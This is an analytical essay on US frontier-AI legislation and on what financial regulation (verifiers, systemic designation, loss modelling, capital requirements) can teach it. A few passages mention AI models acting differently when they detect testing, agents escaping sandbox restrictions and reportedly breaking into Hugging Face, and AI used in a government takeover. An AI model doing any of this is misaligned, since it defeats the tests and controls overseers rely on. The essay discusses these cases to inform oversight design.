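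The verifier would have access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records. At least every six months it would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not soften a draft before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problem, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

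The developer would still choose its verifier. To discourage lenient reviews, the bill would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved fell short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The under secretary could also order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings. These powers are useful, but a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence, because the bill would protect it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

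The judgment verifiers would have to make is harder to defend. Under the bill, a developer has done enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A testing firm can find out whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but it has no special authority to decide how much medical or economic benefit would justify a 1% chance of an epidemic.

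Frimpong's study supports dividing the work in this way. He compared Swiss money-laundering supervision, US securities regulation, EU data protection, EU product checks and Indian securities self-regulation. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026), no single arrangement suited every task. Private bodies did well with limited, specialised work, while tasks that required coercion or strong public accountability needed officials. Officials also had to supervise the private supervisors, which Frimpong calls meta-supervision. Five cases studied through documents cannot settle the matter for AI, but the conclusion is sensible. On this view, a private firm could test whether the model helps with pathogens, and an official would decide how much risk to accept.

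Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Under it, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but the department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

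| | Thomas's SRO | White House accord | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who sets the standards | The SRO, with agency approval | Each company | Commerce sets minimums, and verifiers propose methods | Each company publishes a safety plan |
| Who checks | The SRO's examiners | An auditor the company hires | A licensed verifier the company hires | A registered evaluator |
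| Who can stop a model | The SRO before release, the agency afterwards | The company | The secretary of commerce | A federal judge |

### The FRONTIER Act's prospects

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

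Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan is rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. The original would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's 19 November outline would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

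If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting a rival bill on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The new majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

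*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that none of three panellists from a state legislature, the technology industry and a privacy group expected a comprehensive federal law within a year when they spoke at a conference on 1 December. Even if Congress voted quickly, oversight would take time to begin. If the original text became law on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late December 2027 to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first verifier on the day of that deadline, developers would have until late December 2028 to hire one.

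## Deciding which developers are systemically important

The FRONTIER Act would put its strictest duties on developers whose revenue and spending exceed set levels. Bank regulators also reserve their strictest rules for a few firms, but they choose those firms by estimating how much each one's failure would hurt everyone else.

### How finance identifies systemic firms

The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks on five equally weighted features: size, interconnection (how much the bank and other financial firms owe one another), lack of substitutes (for example, how hard it would be for customers to find another firm to process their payments), complexity and cross-border reach.

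A bank's score for each feature is roughly its share of the total for all the large banks in the sample, in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with $3tn of the sample's $100tn of assets has a 3% share, so it scores 300 for size. If it scored 400 for interconnection, 200 for lack of substitutes, 500 for complexity and 100 for cross-border reach, its average would be 300. An average of 130 or more puts a bank on the global list of about 30 banks, and national supervisors can add a bank that scores less. An average of 300 brings an extra capital requirement of 1.5%, or $15bn for a bank with $1tn of risk-weighted assets. The imaginary bank with $100bn of assets would score 10 for size.

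Insurers and other non-banks differ too much for one formula to determine which are systemically important. In 2008 the US government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which no federal agency had properly overseen. Two years later Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a non-bank if the company's financial distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company under stricter standards. The council has designated four companies, each on the grounds that its distress could threaten financial stability.

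### Dependence and danger

Proposals for AI oversight use "systemic" in two senses. A developer may be systemic because much of the economy depends on it. If hospitals, banks and software firms all relied on one company's model and the company suddenly closed, the damage would spread much as it does when a large bank fails. A developer may also be systemic because one of its models could do great harm, even if the company is solvent and has few customers.

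Dependence on a developer calls for backup suppliers and a plan for another firm to take over the service, while danger from its models calls for testing, safeguards and the power to delay a release. These remedies can conflict. Shutting down a dangerous model would cut off everyone who depended on it, so officials might hesitate to act against the company that most needed regulating, as they have hesitated to let large banks fail.

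The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" to include both significant effects on the European market that come from a model's reach and foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security. The criteria for designating a model include its scores on capability tests and its number of business users.

A developer can be dangerous even if few others depend on it. For example, a start-up with 40 employees might have a specialised biology model that gives real help in designing a pathogen. Nobody outside the company would notice if it closed, and it would score close to zero on all five banking features, but it could still deserve more attention than a chatbot company with 100 million users.

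A cloud provider may train no models, but if its data centres failed, several AI developers and thousands of other businesses could stop work at once. Financial regulators already oversee suppliers of this kind. In 2012 FSOC used a separate power to designate eight clearing houses and payment systems, which most of the market relies on. In November 2025 EU financial regulators designated 19 technology suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector.

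An open-weight developer may have millions of users who don't depend on it, because their copies of its model would keep working if it went bankrupt. Any danger from those copies would also remain.

### Where laws and bills draw the line

Most of the proposed lines rely on computing power, sometimes combined with money.

| | Computing used in training | Money | Can officials add a developer or model below the line? |
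|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Yes |
| Thomas's SRO | At least 10²⁶ | None | Yes, to stop evasion |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | More than 10²⁶ | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10²⁶ | Over $50m of revenue and at least $1bn of AI spending in three years | No |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10²⁶ | Over $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI spending in three years | No |
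| California, "large" | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500m of revenue in the previous year | No |

The EU's threshold is the broadest. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, many of which are now unremarkable. A developer can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It could therefore designate the biology start-up's model if that model counted as general-purpose. The main gap is in oversight before a sale. Mehta notes that tools a developer builds only for its own use remain largely outside the Act.

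Thomas would let officials designate entrants that have plainly arranged their business to avoid the rules. The biology start-up hasn't done that, so the body he proposes wouldn't cover it until officials replaced the computing threshold with a test of capabilities, as he hopes they eventually will. He includes start-ups that train very large models so that they have a say in the rules, and he thinks the cost of taking part is trivial compared with the cost of computing on that scale.

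The FRONTIER Act gives developers more duties at each higher tier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual audit, and very large ones must hire a licensed verifier.

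The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the bill's June draft set a revenue threshold even for the lowest tier, which the state laws did not. The version introduced in July dropped that threshold, but the higher tiers still require both revenue and spending, which leaves a serious gap. Suppose a research company has raised $30bn, spent $12bn of it in three years, and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations that it uses only internally. Because it sells nothing, it would stay in the lowest tier and need no framework, audit or verifier. It wouldn't even have to publish a release report. Congress could close the gap by removing the revenue test, since spending is a better guide to what a laboratory can build. The test makes little difference for a company like Google anyway, because the bill counts affiliates and Google's advertising business easily passes it.

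The bill could also cover companies that pose little danger. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives counts the computing used in the original training run and any later modification. Read literally, this text could make a small firm a frontier developer if it spent a few thousand dollars adjusting a published model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this problem because they generally treat a firm that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original computing.

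California's law has the same weakness as the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers, because a company without revenue is exempt from the duties of a large developer. But a developer with $600m of revenue last year and $800m of AI spending over three years would count as large in California and fall in the lowest federal tier. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the duties in California, New York and Illinois, so this company would no longer have had to publish a safety framework.

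The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system to slow down or stop. It covers systems that cost more than $100m in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500m in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. These thresholds mainly measure commercial success. A new model would have no earnings from the previous year, so its developer could sell it for months before the law applied. The bill is also limited to systems that a company offers to others. Two days before Lieu introduced it, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test that involved an unreleased model.

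### Mehta's tier and the links between laboratories

Mehta adapts the Basel list into a category he calls Systemically Important AI Institutions. A laboratory would belong to it if its failure or compromise would have serious effects across the AI sector because of its capabilities, its share of computing power or its integration into other companies' systems. The designation would apply to the whole laboratory and require it to do more safety work, regardless of how any one model scored.

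Mehta's category combines the two senses, since capabilities are a measure of danger and integration is mostly a measure of dependence. This is a problem because the two call for different duties. Extra testing, for example, does little for a hospital whose supplier has gone out of business. He is also unclear about who could qualify. His definition mentions only laboratories, but his comparison with the Basel rules puts major computing providers under the strictest standards too. He sets no numerical cut-off, so it's hard to say which companies he would include beyond the obvious ones.

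His more original contribution concerns risks that laboratories share. He lists links such as common cloud providers, training data, test suites and outside tools, as well as model architectures and saved versions of models that several laboratories build on, common software for running AI agents, and staff who move between laboratories.

A government coordinator would collect reports from all the laboratories and look for patterns. One warning sign would be the same type of jailbreak working on systems at two or more laboratories within a reporting period. Another would be several laboratories crossing a declared danger threshold at about the same time.

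For example, three laboratories might use the same free software to let their agents run code. If an agent at each one escaped its restrictions through the same flaw, each laboratory might treat the event as a minor bug and fix it privately. The coordinator would see that the three escapes had the same cause and could warn everyone else who used the software. This seems useful even if nobody ever designates an AI company as systemic. The evidence would often be ambiguous, though. A jailbreak that works on two systems may exploit a weakness common to all language models, in which case it isn't evidence of a link between the two companies.

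Mehta uses these links to trigger warnings, whereas the Basel Committee also uses interconnection to decide which banks belong on its list. An AI regulator could do the same. A 20-person firm that maintained the test suite every laboratory relied on would then count as important, even if it trained no models and earned very little.

### Lobbying and avoidance

Companies try to influence where the threshold is set. From 2010, US law applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50bn of assets. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, urged Congress to raise that threshold. Congress raised it to $250bn in 2018, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100bn. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209bn of assets and was under the lighter rules when it failed in 2023. Regulators then decided that its failure threatened the whole financial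 system and protected all its depositors.

Large AI developers might push for a high threshold that exempts them, or a low one that burdens smaller competitors. Mehta warns that heavy compliance costs can protect incumbents because only they can afford to pay. The danger is modest at the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. A $5m audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $50m, but the company would also have spent at least $1bn on AI, so the audit would add at most 0.5% to that spending. A costly duty that began at 10²⁵ operations, with no spending test, would be a more realistic threat to small competitors.

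Firms also adjust their activities to stay below regulatory thresholds. Researchers have found that some large banks cut back certain activities at the end of the year, when the figures for their systemic scores are taken, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. The FRONTIER Act makes this kind of avoidance harder because it adds up revenue and spending over 36 months and repeats the calculation every month. Its computing threshold is easier to avoid, since a developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and improve the model's performance by using more computing for each answer.

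Mehta prefers thresholds that move with the sector, because a company cannot easily plan its releases around a threshold it doesn't know. But moving thresholds would make it harder for a small developer to find out whether the law applied to it. The power to designate individual companies deals with avoidance more directly, but such designations have been hard to sustain in finance.

### FSOC's record

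FSOC designated AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013, three years after Congress gave it the power. It added the insurers Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. By October 2018 none of the four was still designated.

GE Capital sold most of its assets, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council removed its designation as systemically important in 2016. This was arguably a success, because the company had become less dangerous. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, ruling that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into distress, as its own guidance required, or considered what the designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal after President Trump took office. The council, by then led by his Treasury secretary, removed AIG's designation in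 2017 and Prudential's in 2018.

The council then rewrote its approach with each change of administration. Its 2019 guidance made new designations harder, and its 2023 guidance removed several of those obstacles. Mehta notes that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the 2023 guidance. Thomas cites the council as an example of how cumbersome multi-agency committees can be. The eight clearing houses and payment systems have kept their designations, perhaps because few people doubt that the market depends on them.

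If an AI regulator designated the biology start-up, the company could make MetLife's argument, which would be harder to answer here because nobody could reliably estimate how likely the model was to contribute to an epidemic. A statute would have to say that officials need to show only a credible route to serious harm, and specify whether they must weigh that risk against the cost to the company. Otherwise, litigation over the first designation could last years, and the start-up could release its model in the meantime.

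A fixed line avoids this argument because officials don't have to prove anything about a particular company, but it can still be weakened. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, so that fewer companies are covered. Lowering them would take a new law. The under secretary would have to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Those advances let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the thresholds.

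## Whether AI harms can be expressed as a distribution of money losses

Designation determines which developers must meet stricter rules. If one of those rules is a capital requirement, officials also need to know how much harm a developer's systems might do in a bad year and how likely such a year is. Bank regulators use a loss distribution, which gives the probability of every possible loss in money.

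### How bank rules measure risk

Suppose a bank has lent $10bn to a large number of companies. Decades of records suggest that 1% of such borrowers default in an average year and that the bank loses 45% of each loan that fails. The expected loss is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability:

expected loss = sum of (probability × loss) = 1% × 45% × $10bn = $45m

The bank covers this ordinary cost through the interest it charges. It needs capital for the years that are much worse than average, because companies tend to default together in a recession. Regulators measure those years with value-at-risk (VaR), the amount that losses will stay within at a chosen level of confidence. If L is the loss over the coming year:

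VaR at 99.9% = the smallest amount x for which the probability that L ≤ x is at least 99.9%

The Basel Committee's rules for credit risk use a 99.9% confidence level over one year, so losses should exceed the calculated amount about once in 1,000 years. The committee's formula includes an assumption about how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. Under this formula, about 14% of these borrowers would default in such a year and the bank would lose about $630m. Its capital has to cover the $585m above the expected loss, before an adjustment for the length of the loans.

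VaR gives no information about how bad the remaining 0.1% of outcomes are. Expected shortfall is the average loss across those outcomes:

expected shortfall at 99.9% = (1 ÷ 0.001) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from 0.999 to 1

The committee now uses expected shortfall, at 97.5%, for the risk that banks take in trading.

Supervisors can check some of these estimates. If a bank's 99% daily VaR for its trading is accurate, losses should exceed it on two or three of 250 trading days. If they exceed it on ten, supervisors presume that the model is wrong. Nobody can check a 1-in-1,000-year estimate this way, although for loans, banks can at least extrapolate from thousands of actual defaults.

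### An event that kills a million people

Officials need to assign deaths a money value to include them in a loss distribution. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13m to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7m.

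Now suppose someone uses an AI system to cause an epidemic that kills a million people. At $13m per death, the loss is $13tn, or about two-fifths of annual US economic output. For simplicity, assume that in any year either this event happens or there is no loss.

| Chance of the event in a year | Expected loss | VaR at 99.9% | Expected shortfall at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $26bn | $13tn | $13tn |
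| 1 in 1,000 | $13bn | zero | $13tn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3bn | zero | $1.3tn |
| 1 in 100,000 | $130m | zero | $130bn |

Value at risk (VaR) at the 99.9% level is nearly useless when the loss in any year is either zero or $13tn. If the annual chance of the loss is exactly 1 in 1,000, then 99.9% of years have no loss, so VaR is zero. If officials revised the chance up to 1.01 in 1,000, VaR would jump to $13tn. The measure works for a loan book because losses there range smoothly from small to large.

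Expected shortfall has no such jump. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, the event accounts for one hundredth of the worst 0.1% of outcomes, so the average loss across them is $130bn. But below 1 in 1,000, expected shortfall is proportional to the probability, as expected loss is at every probability. If officials' estimate of the probability is wrong by a factor of 100, both measures are wrong by the same factor.

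The $13tn estimate is also doubtful, and probably too low. The $13m figure comes from people's choices about tiny, separate risks, whereas an epidemic on this scale would also close hospitals, stop trade and harm many survivors.

### No loss history

AI developers have no record of catastrophic losses from which to estimate their probability, whereas flood modellers can compare predictions with past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that nobody can validate a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes, and that waiting for the outcomes would defeat the model's purpose.

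The best reply is that engineers estimate the odds of accidents that have never happened by dividing each accident into steps, as they do for nuclear reactors. If an AI-assisted attack needs three things to happen, with chances of 10%, 5% and 2%, the chance of all three is 1 in 10,000. Researchers can study each step even if nobody has completed all three.

But this method leaves out any sequence that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues report the workshop's concern that many current models therefore give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show which defence to pay for first, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much capital would be enough.

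The return investors accept for bearing AI risk might provide an estimate of losses where records cannot. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. A developer would pay investors a yearly return, and the investors would lose their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. The return would equal the expected loss plus a multiple of that loss as a reward for taking the risk. The article's guesses, an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, give a return of 10% to 14%.

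An official could try to estimate a probability from a market price, but the multiple is also unknown. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. A 12% return would imply an expected loss of 4% with a multiple of 2, but only 2% with a multiple of 5. The price would also give officials little information about the largest disasters, since the article predicts that the first bonds will total at most $500m. Investors would lose the same amount in a $1bn disaster as in a $13tn one.

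According to the article, if nobody bought the bonds, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors could not tell what would trigger a loss.

Insurance premiums can also understate risk, because insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues for a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, to cover the main developers for catastrophes. That insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but it would still have few past losses from which to estimate risk.

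### Heavy tails

In some loss distributions, very large losses are rare, but not rare enough for the expected loss to be finite. Suppose that in any year the chance of a loss above $1bn is 1 in 10, the chance of one above $10bn is 1 in 100, the chance of one above $100bn is 1 in 1,000, and so on without end. Losses between $1bn and $10bn add about $230m to the expected loss. Losses between $10bn and $100bn are ten times larger and ten times rarer, so they add another $230m, as does every later band. The total grows without limit, so neither the expected loss nor the expected shortfall is finite.

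The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more general version of this result, which he called the dismal theorem, in a 2009 paper on climate change. When people have little data, their uncertainty about how widely outcomes can vary is enough to make extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as people get poorer. The expected harm then becomes infinite, and a cost-benefit analysis would recommend giving up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly.

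William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The most useful answer is that real losses have a ceiling. Valuing the life of everyone alive at $13m gives a total of a little over $100,000tn, leaving aside whether extinction can be given a monetary value. With that ceiling, the expected loss in the example is just under $2bn.

A ceiling on losses makes the average finite but not necessarily reliable. If the chance of a loss fell only about threefold with each tenfold increase in size, raising the ceiling a hundredfold would raise the expected loss about tenfold. Regulators would need records of many very large losses to tell how quickly the chance actually falls. VaR can be calculated even when the average is not finite (in the first example it is $100bn at 99.9%), but only because it leaves out the size of losses beyond that point.

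### Harms with no agreed price

Some harms people fear from AI have no market price. If a small group used AI systems to take over a government without killing anyone, the value of a statistical life could not be used to estimate the loss, and there are no wages or purchases from which to infer what citizens would pay to keep control of their government.

Defence spending is an imperfect measure of the money value of self-government. The United States spends roughly $900bn a year on defence, partly to protect its self-government, and an economist might treat this as an implicit price. But the spending serves many other purposes, and the amount voters have agreed to pay for protection may be far less than they would lose.

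A better approach is to limit the probability of the event itself, without converting the harm into money, as nuclear regulators do when they set an objective for damage to a reactor's core. California's AI law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly by an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn of damage. The legislature didn't have to decide how many dollars a death is worth. At the federal figure of $13m per death, 50 deaths would come to $650m, which is below the $1bn threshold.

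Officials could set separate numerical limits on the risks of deaths, damage and loss of political control, but they could not base a capital requirement on those limits. A bank can add up its losses on mortgages and company loans because both are in dollars. Without a common unit, officials could not add up the three kinds of harm to get a total for capital to cover.

### Causes that respond to defences

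Attackers tend to study defences and choose the best moment to strike, unlike borrowers who default on a bank loan. Suppose a criminal group plans to use a method that works 10% of the time, and officials block it. A model that covers only this method would show the risk falling to zero, but if the group switches to a method that works 8% of the time, the risk has fallen by only a fifth.

Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In that case, a good test result is weak evidence of how the model will behave later.

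The best reply is that crime can be fairly regular in aggregate, which is why insurers can cover burglary. One group's change of tactics matters less when there are many criminals and many victims. This argument is stronger for common fraud than for a single government's hackers or a single AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Even common cybercrime is volatile. In surveys by the security firm Sophos, the average ransom that companies paid after cyberattacks fell from $2m to $1m between 2024 and 2025.

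Modellers could also include the reactions of attackers and defenders. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible but warn that it requires estimating many more numbers. The alternative is to rebuild simpler models frequently, but the workshop's experts doubted the field had enough people and money to do that.

### Models of AI-assisted cybercrime

The most detailed attempt so far to put money figures on AI misuse covers cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. For each, they estimated the yearly loss without AI and how AI would change it. They followed a six-step method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

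One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues multiplied four numbers:

yearly loss = 10 groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8m of damage = $102m

The 6.4% is the product of the chances that an attacker completes each step, such as getting in, running malicious software and moving to other computers on the network. The table varies one input at a time between its low and high estimates, which are meant to be the 5th and 95th percentiles, and leaves the others unchanged.

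| Input | Best estimate | Low to high | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10m to $410m |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 75 to 500 | $38m to $256m |
| Chance that the first break-in works | 60% | 25% to 90% | $43m to $154m |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8m | about $0.35m to $1.9m | $45m to $243m |

Uncertainty about the number of groups is enough to make the highest estimate 40 times the lowest. The team estimated the number of groups from a chain of assumptions about how many criminals work in groups of this size, choose targets of this size and use this method. Three ways of calculating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the team settled on 200. Attempts are hard to count because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. This crime is common and doesn't require AI, so estimates for a rarer or newer harm would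 be less reliable.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine took part. They judged how each input would change if AI could complete particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, then discussed and revised their answers. Because this process takes weeks, the experts covered only the ransom scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible numbers. The team then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

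With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by top government hackers and for ransom attacks on large companies. The AI-generated answers suggested that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues think the fall also reflects a flaw in those answers, which often gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI.

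The human and AI-generated estimates for the ransom scenario agreed closely on the chance that each step would succeed, but differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers. In places, the human experts predicted an increase in total loss more than ten times larger than the AI-generated estimates did. The average of the human estimates was also above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, which means that a few very bad outcomes accounted for much of that average.

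The team may have underestimated the most extreme losses. They asked experts for a best guess and a plausible range, and they acknowledge that people struggle to judge rare disasters this way. They suggest that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and needs separate modelling. But their estimates could also be too high, because they left out improvements in defence on the assumption that attackers would adopt AI faster. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

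Jackson and colleagues raise the problem that modellers usually treat the inputs as independent, although AI probably improves many of them together. If a better model made each of nine steps 10% more likely to succeed, the chance of completing all nine would rise by a factor of 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. Someone who considered each step separately might think the change was small.

Jackson and others propose a different design that estimates the probability that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cross a set threshold. It uses a Bayesian network, a map of which factors influence which others, and includes defences among the factors. Its weakness is the number of estimates it needs. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no factors, those factors can combine in 1,024 ways, and in the basic version of the method someone has to supply a probability for each combination.

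The workshop's answer to this uncertainty was to build several models and compare them. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold, yet both could show that one defence would help more than another. That comparison can help a company decide where to spend its safety budget. But a capital rule depends on the amount of damage, and for loss of control there is no past event from which to start estimating it.

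### Why banks lost their own models for operational risk

Bank regulators have already tried to estimate rare losses from operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It is the banking category nearest to AI harm because it covers fraud, computer failures, cyberattacks and legal penalties. The size of these losses also has little to do with the size of a particular loan or investment.

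Under rules that the Basel Committee issued in 2004, large banks could use approved models to calculate how much capital to hold for operational risk. Each bank estimated the yearly loss that it should exceed only once in 1,000 years on average (the 99.9% level), using its own records, other banks' losses, imagined scenarios and judgements about its controls. The rules generally required only five years of the bank's own records. A single huge fine, or a different choice of mathematical curve for extreme losses, could greatly change the result.

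In 2016 the committee proposed to end the use of these models because they were too complex and their results were too hard to compare between banks. It confirmed the decision in December 2017. Banks kept their own models for many types of loan, where they have far more defaults to learn from.

The replacement is a formula based mainly on a bank's income. A bank with €2bn of the relevant income needs €270m of capital, and national regulators may adjust that amount for the bank's average losses over the past ten years. If those losses are twice the formula's baseline, the requirement rises by about 24%. The EU and the UK chose not to use the adjustment.

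An AI regulator that let developers model their own catastrophic losses would have less data than the Basel Committee had. Developers, like banks, would also have an incentive to choose flattering assumptions. Officials could give the modelling to an independent body, which would address the incentive but not the lack of data. They could instead copy the approach that replaced banks' own models and base each developer's capital requirement on its revenue or spending, but then a careful developer would need as much capital as a careless one of the same size.

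## Capital reserves and bonds scaled to risk

A capital requirement based on a developer's revenue would be easy to calculate, and the Basel Committee now treats banks' operational risk in much the same way. Whether the requirement would make anyone safer depends on what the capital is for. Capital serves four purposes in a bank, and some of them suit an AI developer better than others.

### The four jobs of bank capital

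Capital covers losses, as it did when the hypothetical bank lost $3bn. Money set aside by an AI developer could likewise compensate its victims for harm that money can repair, such as the damage from an attack that wrecks a hospital's computers.

Capital also makes owners bear losses that they would otherwise pass on, which gives them a reason to be careful. The same would be true of AI developers only if the money at stake is the owners' own. If an insurer pays instead, the victims get the same compensation but the owners lose much less.

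Risk weights make risky business dearer. Regulators would need something similar for AI models, without the default records that banks have for loans.

Finally, supervisors use a bank's capital ratio to decide when to intervene. Of the functions of bank capital, this one transfers least well to AI developers, because a bank's capital usually shrinks over months as its loans go bad, while a developer's reserve would stay full until a disaster happened.

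A capital ratio would be nearly meaningless for AI developers. Shareholders supply much of their money, so a developer with $100bn of assets might owe only $40bn, giving it a capital ratio of 60%, several times what any bank needs. But its assets would be chips, data centres, software and contracts, which could lose much of their value after a disaster. Proposals for AI therefore require the developer to set aside safe assets or have someone else promise to pay.

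### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it could owe more in damages than it can pay. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100m of assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, and spend too little on running it safely.

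Suppose an AI developer has $2bn of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $20bn of harm, for which it would be liable. A safeguard costing $15m a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent 0.5% × $20bn = $100m of expected harm a year, far more than it costs. But the owners can lose only $2bn, so it would save them 0.5% × $2bn = $10m a year, which is less than it costs. If they had $20bn at stake, they would buy it.

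This is the main argument for requiring money in advance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a rule that lets people take part in a dangerous activity only if they own enough assets. In his model, the rule keeps out the poorest, who would take the least care, but does not make anyone else more careful. It also shuts out some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks, so the best requirement is lower than the full harm. Companies can also raise money to meet the requirement. Shavell cites a model in which owners do this by investing more in the firm, which then takes more care.

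In an earlier version of the paper, Shavell (2002) adds that asset requirements are desirable only when the victims are not the firm's customers. That condition would often hold for AI, because most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would not be the developer's customers. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh changed the model so that care reduces the size of an accident instead of its probability. They found that it might then be best to ban people who could not pay for the harm. An AI developer can influence both the size and the probability of an accident, so the theory does not settle how high the requirement should be.

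Trout asked in 2025 which developers could pay a $20bn liability, about the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plainly could. Many start-ups could not, because most of their value lay in software and in employees who might leave. OpenAI might have raised the money, or its investors might have rushed to get out. The largest start-ups now take in tens of billions of dollars a year, so they would find it easier to pay, but smaller developers still could not.

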